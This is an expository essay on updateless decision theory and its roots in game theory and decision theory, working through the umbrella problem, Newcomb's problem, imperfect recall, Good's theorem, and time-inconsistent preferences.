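# Updateless Decision Theory and the Academic Results Behind It

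## Decision trees, updating, and what the theory changes

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In most theories of rational choice, an agent who learns something revises her probabilities and then picks the act that looks best given the new ones. Under UDT, she uses her original probabilities to choose the best single plan that covers every situation she might face, and then does what that plan prescribes for the situation she is in.

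In everyday problems, the two procedures give the same answer. Game theorists and economists had explained much of why before 2009, in results about planning, memory and commitment that go back to the 1940s. They had also found problems where the answers differ, and UDT is one view about what an agent should do in those problems.

### An umbrella and a forecast

Someone is about to go for a long walk and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is: 5 for staying dry but encumbered, 0 for getting wet, 10 for walking dry with free hands. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

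$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the outcomes and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

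Now suppose she hears a forecast before she sets out. Before hearing it, she assigns probability 0.45 to a forecast of rain followed by rain, 0.05 to a forecast of rain followed by dry weather, 0.15 to a dry forecast followed by rain, and 0.35 to a dry forecast followed by dry weather. These four probabilities are her prior. The two outcomes with rain still add up to 0.6.

A decision tree lays such a problem out as branching paths. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give the definitions that economists use. Chance moves at some branching points, the decision maker moves at the others, and every complete path ends in a payoff. In the umbrella problem, chance picks one of the four combinations of weather and forecast, and then the decision maker acts, so there are four points at which she may have to choose. An information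 set is a group of points that she cannot distinguish when she has to act. The two points after a forecast of rain form one information set, because she doesn't know whether rain is coming, and the two points after a dry forecast form another.

A policy is a complete rule that gives an action for every information set. (Economists say "strategy".) It cannot give different actions at two points in the same set, because she would not know which of them to carry out. With two actions and two information sets she has four policies to compare under the prior:

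| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 |
| Never take it | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Take it only after a forecast of rain | 0.5 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 = 6 |
| Take it only after a dry forecast | 0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 |

The policy of following the forecast wins.

She could also randomise. A randomised policy assigns a lottery over actions to each information set, and the agent draws from it afresh each time she reaches the set. If she takes the umbrella after a forecast of rain and tosses a coin after a dry one, she can expect 5.5, halfway between the first and third policies in the table, so she gains nothing by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein, following a result Isbell published in 1957, prove that a randomised policy can beat every fixed one only if some path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once.

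Before a walk, most people would wait for the forecast, revise the probability of rain, and compare the two acts rather than draw up a table of policies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain given a forecast is the prior probability of rain and that forecast together, divided by the prior probability of that forecast. Updating means replacing the prior with such conditional probabilities. After a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, so taking the umbrella yields 5 and leaving it yields 1. After a dry forecast, the chance is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, so taking the umbrella yields 5 and leaving it yields 7. The walker therefore takes the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leaves it at home otherwise, which is also the policy that scored highest in the table.

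This is no accident of the numbers. Write $f$ for the forecast, $w$ for the weather and $\pi(f)$ for the action that policy $\pi$ gives after forecast $f$. The expected utility of the policy under the prior then splits into one term for each forecast:

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_f P(f)\sum_w P(w\mid f)\,U(\pi(f),w)$$

The inner sum is what she calculates after updating. Each term contains only the action for its own forecast, and $P(f)$ is a fixed positive number, so maximizing every inner sum also maximizes the total. The argument depends on three facts that are easy to overlook in such a simple case. Her policy does not change how often each forecast comes, what she would have done after one forecast makes no difference on a day when she hears the other, and she still remembers the forecast when she reaches the door.

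### Newcomb's problem

The definition of expected utility did not specify what the probability of an outcome "if the agent does $A$" means. The umbrella problem can be solved without settling this, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem in which the meaning matters a great deal, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it.

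An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it guessed that she would one-box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right in 99% of earlier cases.

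| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In evidential decision theory (EDT), $P_A(o)$ is the ordinary conditional probability $P(o\mid A)$. The agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing has an expected value of 990,000 dollars. If she two-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.01, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. She therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, and with utility proportional to money, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

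An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) instead chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Her choice now cannot change whether the million is in the box. Let $x$ be her probability that it is there. One-boxing is then worth $1{,}000{,}000x$, and two-boxing is worth $1{,}001{,}000x + 1{,}000(1-x) = 1{,}000{,}000x + 1{,}000$. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more for every value of $x$, so she takes both boxes.

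The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal decision theorists' reply, which is that this is "an unusual case that rewards irrationality". Whatever is in the opaque box, the one-boxer would have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both. The article also describes a compromise that bears on planning. A causal decision theorist can grant that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes.

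### The updateless proposal

UDT makes two changes to the standard picture. The agent ranks policies by their expected utility under her prior, without first updating on her observation, and then does what the best policy prescribes for that observation. She also treats everything that depends logically on the output of her decision procedure as a consequence of her choice, whether or not her act causes it. The entry on UDT at LessWrong, the internet forum where Dai published the idea, defines the theory by its use of prior beliefs, whereas CDT and EDT both choose an action using the agent's beliefs after observing. Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, already uses the wider notion of consequence, since it treats the agent as a program choosing its own output. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss the two ideas separately, as "policy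 selection" and "logical counterfactuals".

Two events can be logically dependent even when neither affects the other. For example, if two people each enter 6288 + 1048 on a working calculator, both displays will show 7336. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a close relative of UDT, applies this comparison to Newcomb's problem. To the extent that the predictor makes no mistakes, the prediction and the act must match, just as the two displays do.

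The same holds for two identical deterministic programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows CDT assigns a fixed probability $p$ to its copy's cooperating. It calculates an expected payoff of $2p$ for cooperating and $2p + 1$ for defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But the two programs must make the same move. A program that treats its copy's move as depending on its own output therefore compares only two outcomes, 2 for each or 1 for each, and cooperates.

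Newcomb's problem tests only this wider notion of consequence. The agent observes nothing about the prediction before she chooses, so there is a single information set and a policy is just an act. Her updated probabilities equal her prior, so refusing to update makes no difference. She one-boxes because she counts the prediction among the things her choice settles.

MacDermott and colleagues make the separation precise with three formulas. Let $D$ be the agent's decision, $\tilde D$ the rule that produces it, and $Obs$ whatever she has observed. The operator $do(\cdot)$ stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts its links to its own causes. Each kind of agent maximises a different quantity:

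- CDT: $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=d),\,Obs]$
- EDT: $\mathbb{E}[U\mid D=d,\,Obs]$
- Functional decision theory: $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$

The third formula has no term for observations, which is what they mean by updatelessness. It also evaluates the agent's rule, whereas CDT evaluates the act. In Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to the rule, so changing the rule changes the prediction in an ordinary physical sense. On their analysis, an agent who evaluates rules would therefore one-box without any logical notion of causation. The twin programs are a harder case because physically altering one program's rule leaves the other's unchanged, and only the logical reading of dependence leads to cooperation. Newcomb's problem therefore gives weaker support to logical consequences than its fame might suggest.

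The effect of refusing to update is visible in a variant where the second box is transparent too, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to one-box upon seeing it. An agent who follows EDT and sees the million now takes both boxes, as CDT also recommends, because her choice gives no further evidence about contents she can already see, and 1,001,000 dollars is more than 1,000,000. Under the prior, however, it is better to have a policy of taking one box when the million is there and both when it is not. If the predictor is again right 99% of the time, this policy has an expected value of 990,010 dollars, against 11,000 for always taking both. The umbrella argument fails here because it treated $P(f)$ as fixed, whereas how likely the agent is to see a full box depends on what she would do on seeing it. When an agent who follows the better policy sees the million,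 she leaves behind 1,000 dollars that she can also see, even though leaving them no longer gains her anything.

The prior can also favour refusing a payment that an updating agent would make. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein bring against EDT, a trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program, and who knows whether there is a scandal, demands $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The researcher's message explains this rule. Once the message arrives, a program that follows EDT calculates that paying would mean no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so it pays. Under the prior, however, a policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average and a policy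 of refusing loses $0.6 million, since the scandal is equally likely under both. CDT also refuses, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Economists found a conflict between planning and updating through a different problem. In a 1997 paper by Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver must leave a highway at the second of two exits that he cannot tell apart, and he wants to change his best plan as soon as he reaches one of them. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a September 2009 post, introduced the puzzle to the forum where Dai had just proposed his theory. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* explains that the puzzle belongs with Newcomb's problem because the driver's poor memory alone logically correlates his two choices.

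## 1944–1967: when planning in advance and updating agree

### One choice or many

The idea of a policy comes from game theory. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they called it a strategy. A chess player normally thinks about a move when her turn comes, but if she had a complete strategy, she could write it down beforehand and have a clerk play for her. A game with many moves then becomes one in which each player makes only one choice, her strategy. The strategy must cover even the positions that the player will never reach if she follows it, a feature that Piccione and Rubinstein keep in their own definition.

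Abraham Wald applied the idea to statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he treated the statistician as someone who has to act on data, for instance by accepting or rejecting a shipment after testing a few items from it. A decision function gives an act for every possible test result, so it is a policy. Wald called decision functions "Bayes solutions" if they maximise expected utility relative to some probability distribution. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey calls himself a Bayesian in this sense, but not in the sense of someone who revises their probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

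An agent can also work through the problem one step at a time, but she needs a probability for every chance move. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls teaching Wald's theory at Columbia before he moved to Harvard, where he drew decision trees for business students who knew little mathematics. In his standard tree, the agent chooses an experiment, chance produces a result, the agent chooses an act, and chance reveals the truth. Raiffa had little need for such a tree at Columbia, because statisticians there accepted only the probabilities of a result given an assumed truth. A Bayesian also has a prior over the truth, so she can calculate the probabilities at both chance moves.

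The walker with the umbrella waited for the forecast and then compared two acts. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer called this step-by-step method analysis in extensive form. They called the comparison of whole decision rules analysis in normal form, and showed that the two are equivalent. The extensive form takes far less work. If the forecast had ten grades instead of two, the walker would have to compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies in normal form, but make only ten choices between two acts in extensive form.

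### Why the two methods agree

Let $w$ range over the possible states of the world, let $P(w)$ be the prior probability of $w$, and let $o(w)$ be what the agent observes in that state. A policy $s$ gives the action $s(o)$ after observation $o$, and $U(w,a)$ is the utility of doing $a$ in state $w$. The expected utility of the policy under the prior is

$$V(s)=\sum_w P(w)\,U\big(w,s(o(w))\big)$$

This formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that neither $P(w)$ nor the observation $o(w)$ depends on the policy $s$. This holds by definition in the decision theory Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Savage's states are ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control. The second assumption is that the policy affects the payoff in $w$ only through $s(o(w))$, the action she takes in that state.

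Now collect the states in which she makes the same observation:

$$V(s)=\sum_o\;\sum_{w:\,o(w)=o}P(w)\,U(w,s(o))$$

As with the two forecasts, no action appears in more than one group, so she can maximise each group separately. Dividing a group by $P(o)$, the total probability of its states, turns each $P(w)$ into $P(w\mid o)$ without changing the ranking of the actions. The result is the updating agent's calculation.

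The converse holds too. If a policy prescribes an inferior action after some observation with positive probability, replacing that action with a better one raises $V$, so the policy was not planning-optimal. After an observation with probability zero, however, a planning-optimal policy can prescribe any action, and Bayes' rule does not define a posterior because it would require dividing by zero.

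The proof also relies on the agent's still having her observation when she acts. This is trivial when she observes once and acts once, but much less so when there are several stages. Planning and updating therefore agree under three conditions:

1. The probabilities of states do not depend on the policy.
2. Payoffs in a state depend only on choices made in that state.
3. Recall is perfect.

A change to the umbrella problem shows what the second condition rules out. Suppose a neighbour knows the walker's policy and, on days with a dry forecast, gives her a present worth 6 if she would go without an umbrella after a forecast of rain. Never taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, while following the forecast still has 6. Yet once she hears a forecast of rain, she still does better to take the umbrella, since she gets no present that day whatever she does. Her action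 after a forecast of rain now also appears in the group for dry forecasts, so she cannot maximise the groups one at a time.

### Several stages

Suppose that the agent observes $o_1$, does $a_1$, observes $o_2$ and then does $a_2$. Her second observation may depend on her first act as well as on the state, as when a larger sample yields more data. Backward induction starts with the last act. For every possible history she calculates the value of continuing in the best way:

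$$W(o_1,a_1,o_2)=\max_{a_2}\sum_w P(w\mid o_1,a_1,o_2)\,U(w,a_1,a_2)$$

She then chooses the first act by averaging these values over what she might see next:

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{o_2}P(o_2\mid o_1,a_1)\,W(o_1,a_1,o_2)$$

Each step can repeat the one-stage argument because at the second stage she remembers everything she knew and did at the first. Each second-stage group therefore lies inside a single first-stage group, so she can settle the last act and replace it with a number before she turns to the first.

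Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, the agent's experience at a point in the tree is the sequence of information sets she has passed through and actions she has taken, ending with her current information set. Recall is perfect if she has the same experience at every point in the same information set. A policy is time consistent if, at every information set she reaches, no other policy for the rest of the tree has a higher expected payoff given her updated beliefs. With perfect recall, a policy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

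Only the third condition appears in this result because an ordinary decision tree already guarantees the other two. Its chance moves have fixed probabilities, and each payoff belongs to one path. This may help explain why the conflict economists found in such trees concerned memory.

In a simplified version of one of Piccione and Rubinstein's problems, forgetting makes an agent want to depart from her best plan. She sees a coin land heads or tails. After heads, she can stop and collect 2, or play on. After tails, she has to play on. If she plays on, she forgets how the coin landed and has to guess. She gets 3 for correctly guessing heads, 4 for correctly guessing tails, and nothing for a wrong guess. Her best plan is to stop after heads and guess tails if she plays on, which has an expected payoff of (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But when she sees heads, she would like to play on and guess heads, to get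 3 instead of 2. Because she forgets the result, she has to make the same guess after heads and after tails, and guessing heads would get her nothing after tails.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that optimal and time-consistent policies coincide even under a condition weaker than perfect recall. The tree must have no absentmindedness, and whenever the agent cannot tell apart two points whose paths split at a chance move, both paths must have taken her through the same information sets. This condition allows her to forget some of her own actions, but not what she has learned about chance moves.

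Even so, an agent who forgets her actions can miss the best plan if she reviews one choice at a time. Suppose she goes left or right twice, forgets the first choice before she makes the second, and gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 otherwise. If she plans to go left twice, changing either choice alone lowers her payoff to 0, so she finds the better plan only by reconsidering both choices together. With perfect recall she cannot get stuck this way, because a policy is optimal if no single change can improve it at any information set, including those it would never reach.

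### Randomising in advance and on the spot

Kuhn also compared two ways of randomising. With a mixed strategy, the agent draws a complete fixed policy once, at the start, and carries it out. With a randomised policy, which Kuhn called a "behavior strategy", she draws an action at each information set. Kuhn's theorem is that recall is perfect if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent randomised policy, one that gives the same probability of reaching each point in the tree. To construct it, she considers, at each information set, only the fixed policies that could have brought her there, and gives each action the probability that a policy drawn from among them prescribes it. With perfect recall, all the points in the set share the same history of her own moves, so drawing again does not change the probability of reaching any point in the tree.

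The agent who chooses left or right twice shows why the theorem fails without perfect recall. If she tosses a coin once, at the start, she can go left twice half the time and right twice the other half. If she tosses a coin separately at each choice, she will sometimes go left and then right.

This can hurt a player who has an opponent. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a game of matching pennies in which Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day, having forgotten what it was. He loses if the two moves differ. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, Bob can secure an average of 0 by tossing one coin beforehand and using the result both times. If he draws separately each time, the most he can guarantee is an average of −0.5. Fox and colleagues show that when players draw separately at each decision, this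 game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

An agent with no opponent has no use for a draw at the start. The expected utility of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected utilities of fixed policies, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. Isbell's result of 1957 concerns draws at the time of action. Suppose that no path meets the same information set twice. Take any one set, let $\beta(a)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ there, and hold the rest of her policy fixed. Her expected payoff then has the form

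$$\gamma+\sum_a \beta(a)\,\gamma_a$$

where $\gamma$ comes from the paths that miss the set and $\gamma_a$ from the paths on which she does $a$ there. None of these numbers depends on $\beta$. She therefore loses nothing by always choosing the action with the largest $\gamma_a$. If she repeats this at every information set, she arrives at a fixed policy at least as good as the randomised one she started with.

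With absentmindedness, the same probability can appear more than once in a path's contribution to the expected payoff, so the expression is no longer linear. Suppose a path passes through one information set twice, and the agent gets 1 if she chooses action A the first time and action B the second time, and 0 otherwise. A fixed policy never earns the 1, because it chooses the same action both times. If A and B are her only actions and she chooses A with probability $p$ on each visit, she earns the 1 with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half. One can assign payoffs like these in any tree with absentmindedness, and randomising then beats every fixed policy.

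Piccione and Rubinstein report that Isbell saw a decision maker with imperfect recall as an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act at different times, rather than as one person with a bad memory. The organisation may have to keep its instructions simple, or its agents may be unable to tell each other what they know. A policy is then the complete set of instructions. Fox and colleagues also include teams with imperfect communication among the cases that need models with imperfect recall.

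This reading clarifies the coin problem. Suppose one employee sees heads and another, who has not seen the coin, makes the guess. The first employee would like to play on and have the second guess heads, but he cannot change his colleague's instructions, which are to guess tails. Playing on would therefore earn nothing, while stopping earns 2, so he follows the plan. He would want to depart from it only if he treated both decisions as his to revise. It is harder to say whether one person with a poor memory should reason like the employee, because she also makes the later choice herself.

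### Free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He was criticising the view that probability is a logical relation between statements. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and another given that fact and many others, and both are correct. I. J. Good answered Ayer in 1967 by proving that an agent who updates and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making an observation before she acts, provided that observing does not itself lower her utility.

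Torsell sets out the proof. Let $P(H_i)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $H_i$, let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of the observation. Define

$$f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This is what act $j$ contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the result is $E_k$. An agent who looks first can choose a different act for each result, while an agent who does not look must choose one act for all of them. The theorem then follows from a simple inequality:

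$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The umbrella problem gives these values:

| | Forecast of rain | Dry forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Better of the two | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The walker expects 6 if she listens to the forecast and 5 if she does not. If the forecast were so poor that the chance of rain was 0.65 after a forecast of rain and 0.55 after a dry one, she would take the umbrella either way and gain nothing by listening. In general, an observation has positive value unless one act is optimal after every result.

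The theorem combines two facts about policies. Information gives the agent more policies to choose from, and she can still follow any of the old ones by ignoring what she learns. By the agreement result, an agent who updates will act on the best policy in this larger set. Good applied the same reasoning to evidence a person already has. He treated this evidence as a record and counted consulting it as another free observation.

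Others had reached similar results earlier. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, and a proof in Savage's book. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to agents who revise their probabilities on evidence they are not certain of.

The theorem fails if looking has side effects, or if the choice to look is itself evidence. Schwarz gives several cases in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In the simplest, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and would enjoy the novel more. She can find out who the villain is before she chooses. She does better not to, because the information, though free, would spoil the novel and so change the payoff of reading it.

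In another of his cases, an agent who follows causal decision theory must take a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put 1 dollar in the black box if he expected her to look, or 2 dollars in the white box if he did not, and has left the other box empty. The agent at first gives each prediction a probability of one half. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, with an expected payoff of 1 dollar. If she looks, the rain is irrelevant, but the fact that she looked makes her confident that the predictor expected it. She then takes the black box, which on her original probabilities is worth 50 cents.

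Schwarz also offers the agent in Newcomb's problem a look inside the opaque box, and the predictor takes her response to the offer into account. An agent who follows evidential decision theory would take both boxes whatever she saw. Looking would therefore leave her with the low expected payoff of a two-boxer, so evidential decision theory requires her to turn down free information. An agent who would take one box whatever she saw could look without losing anything, since her policy, and so the prediction, would stay the same.

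### Where each condition fails

The first condition fails in Newcomb's problem, where the probability that the opaque box holds a million varies with the policy that the predictor foresees. On the causal view, it fails only for a plan made before the prediction. Schwarz notes that one can also describe the problem with states that satisfy the condition: "the prediction is accurate" and "the prediction is inaccurate". But if both boxes are transparent and the prediction is accurate, an agent whose policy is to one-box sees a full box, while one whose policy is to two-box sees an empty one. What an agent observes then depends on her policy as well as on the state, so states can no longer be grouped by what she observes in them, as the proof requires.

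The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging, a 2009 puzzle in which the agent's reward when a coin lands one way depends on whether she would have paid if it had landed the other way.

The third fails for the absent-minded driver, who meets the same information set twice on one road. If he never turns off, he reaches each exit with probability 1, and the two probabilities add up to 2. Piccione and Rubinstein still divide by this sum to get his beliefs about where he is, but they point out that the calculation then resembles Bayes' rule only in notation.

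## 1956–2002: plans that a later self would abandon

### A bottle of wine

An agent with a perfect memory can still abandon her best plan if her preferences change over time. Suppose someone owns a bottle of wine that would give her 5 units of pleasure if she drank it this year, 8 next year and 15 the year after. She gives pleasure a weight of 1 in the current year, 0.5 a year away and 0.4 two years away.

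| | Value to her this year | Value to her next year |
|---|---|---|
| Drink it this year | 5 | |
| Drink it next year | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 8 |
| Drink it the year after | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

A woman has a bottle that she would most like to open in two years. Next year she will want to open it at once, although she will have learned and forgotten nothing in the meantime. Strotz (1955–56), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed conflicts of this kind and described three ways in which people respond to them.

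Strotz calls someone who fails to notice the conflict a spendthrift. Such an owner puts the bottle away for two years, opens it after one, and ends up with the outcome she ranked last at the start. An owner who does notice can bind herself, for instance by giving the bottle to a friend who will not return it early. Strotz calls this precommitment, and he thought it explained why people put money into savings clubs with poor returns. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. If the owner cannot bind herself, she can still look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz calls consistent planning. She rules out the two-year plan because she knows she would not keep to it, compares 5 with 4, and drinks the wine today. Being able to bind herself would be worth one unit, the difference between 6 and 5.

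The conflict comes from how she discounts the future. This year, pleasure in two years counts for 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 as much as pleasure in one year. Next year that ratio will fall to 0.5, because the nearer date will then be the present. Strotz proves that an agent who keeps reviewing her plan will always confirm it if and only if each unit of delay multiplies the weight by the same constant, so that $\lambda(t)=k^t$. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, the owner would rank the second and third years in the same order this year and next.

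She could also wait two years because that was her plan, but Strotz considers it irrational to keep following a plan merely because it was once optimal.

### One person as several selves

Strotz writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he compares them to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest brother divides the income from an estate and then dies. The current head may therefore set up an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he likes best while he still can. Consistent planning is then the solution to a game between successive players, each of whom chooses what is best by his own preferences, given what the later ones will do.

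Shefrin and Thaler developed the idea in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), modelling a person as an organisation in which a far-sighted planner has to manage a series of short-sighted doers. Later work also used multiple selves to model agents who forget. But Siniscalchi, in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011), reports the objection that economists normally treat the individual as a single agent, and he shows how to describe consistent planning without dividing her up. For example, if the wine owner would rather commit to the third year than to the second, but places no value on keeping the third year open when the second is open too, her present preferences reveal that she expects to give in.

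If a person's earlier and later selves have different aims, it is hard to see why the first self should have authority over the rest. Strotz doubted that one could even say which self's wishes ought to count. This doubt gives an agent less reason to abandon a plan when her aims stay the same and only her probabilities change, as when she updates on an observation.

### An urn and three choosers

An agent who does not maximise expected utility can abandon a plan even when her aims never change. Siniscalchi gives an example based on an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball. Before learning anything about it, the agent chooses between a safe option and a bet. The safe option pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue. If she bets, she first learns whether the ball is green,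 and if it isn't, she guesses amber or blue and wins 1 if she is right. A green ball pays 1 whichever option she chose.

She doesn't know the composition of the urn, so she values each policy by its lowest expected payoff across all possible compositions. Economists use this rule to describe people who dislike unknown probabilities.

| Policy | Amber | Blue | Green | Lowest expected payoff at the start |
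|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bet, then guess amber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Bet, then guess blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Guessing blue pays off on sixty of the ninety balls, whatever the proportion. Guessing amber might pay off on only thirty, since there may be no green balls. Her best policy is therefore to bet and then guess blue.

Now suppose she bets and learns that the ball is not green. She uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities under each possible composition. The chance of amber is at least 1/3, its value if all sixty unknown balls are blue, while the chance of blue could be zero. The lowest expected payoff is now 1/3 for guessing amber and 0 for guessing blue, so she wants to guess amber.

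A naive chooser does not foresee this. She bets, intending to guess blue, but then guesses amber, which is worth 1/3 by her original valuation. A sophisticated chooser follows Strotz's consistent planning. She knows that if she bets she will guess amber, so she takes the safe option, worth 1/2. A resolute chooser bets and guesses blue as planned, which is worth 2/3.

The three agreement conditions all hold here. The composition of the urn doesn't depend on her policy, each payoff depends only on what she does in that state, and she forgets nothing. The earlier proof fails here because it also assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, which is a sum with a separate term for each observation. The lowest expected payoff is not such a sum. The worst urn for the policy of guessing amber has no green balls, while every urn is equally good for the policy of guessing blue. She cannot find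 the worst case for one part of a policy without considering the rest of it.

A trader could exploit the naive chooser. Suppose she has a ticket for "bet, then guess amber". Before the draw, she would pay 0.1 to exchange it for "bet, then guess blue", whose value is 2/3 instead of 1/3. If the ball is not green, she would then pay another 0.1 to change back, having spent 0.2 to end up with the ticket she started with. If the ball is green, she has paid 0.1 for nothing, since both tickets pay 1.

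The sophisticated chooser avoids this trap, but she may refuse free information. Once she has taken the bet, she would rather name a colour before learning whether the ball is green, because she would then name blue and secure 2/3, whereas if she waited she would name amber. Good's theorem does not apply to her because it assumes expected utility. Siniscalchi points out that her refusal makes sense as a way of limiting her own later options.

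### Whether the past should count

Suppose a green ball pays nothing instead of 1. The policy of guessing amber is still worth 1/3, but the value of guessing blue falls to 0 and that of the safe option to 1/6. The agent now plans to guess amber and still wants to when the time comes. Changing the prize for green has reversed her ranking of the two guesses, even though she guesses only if the ball is not green.

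The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that rational agents cannot have such preferences. Once she has learned that the ball is not green, the two versions of the problem offer her the same options with the same consequences. If only the consequences still open to her matter, she must make the same guess in both. Hammond also required that the shape of the tree make no difference, a principle that the philosopher Edward McClennen quotes and discusses in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen interprets this as implying that choosing step by step must lead to the same consequences as choosing a complete plan at the start, so she must rank the two plans the same way whatever green pays.

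This conclusion is an instance of Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, their ranking must not depend on what that outcome is. When the agent knows the probabilities, the corresponding principle is the independence axiom: if she prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, she must also prefer a mixture of $p$ with a third lottery to the same mixture of $q$ with that third lottery. Hammond derived expected utility from his requirements on choices in decision trees and a continuity condition. He returned to the argument in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022).

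Many people break the independence axiom. In a problem due to Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred numbered balls. One option pays five million dollars on balls 2 to 11 and nothing on ball 1. The other pays one million on balls 1 to 11. Both pay the same amount on the remaining 89 balls. When that amount is one million, many people take the second option, which guarantees them a million. When it is zero, many take the first. If they could choose again after learning that the ball was one of the first eleven, they would face the same choice in both cases. A person who had planned to choose differently in the two cases, but now considered only the outcomes still possible, would have to abandon one of her plans.

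Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended such people against the charge that they must be inconsistent. Gul and Lantto (1990) report in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* that he replied that the charge assumes the separation between branches that these people reject. On his view, a risk that an agent has already borne still affects her later preferences. In the urn problem, she continues to count the prize for green as part of the gamble she took. After learning that the ball is not green, she still values guessing blue at 2/3 and guessing amber at 1/3, and she carries out her plan without struggle.

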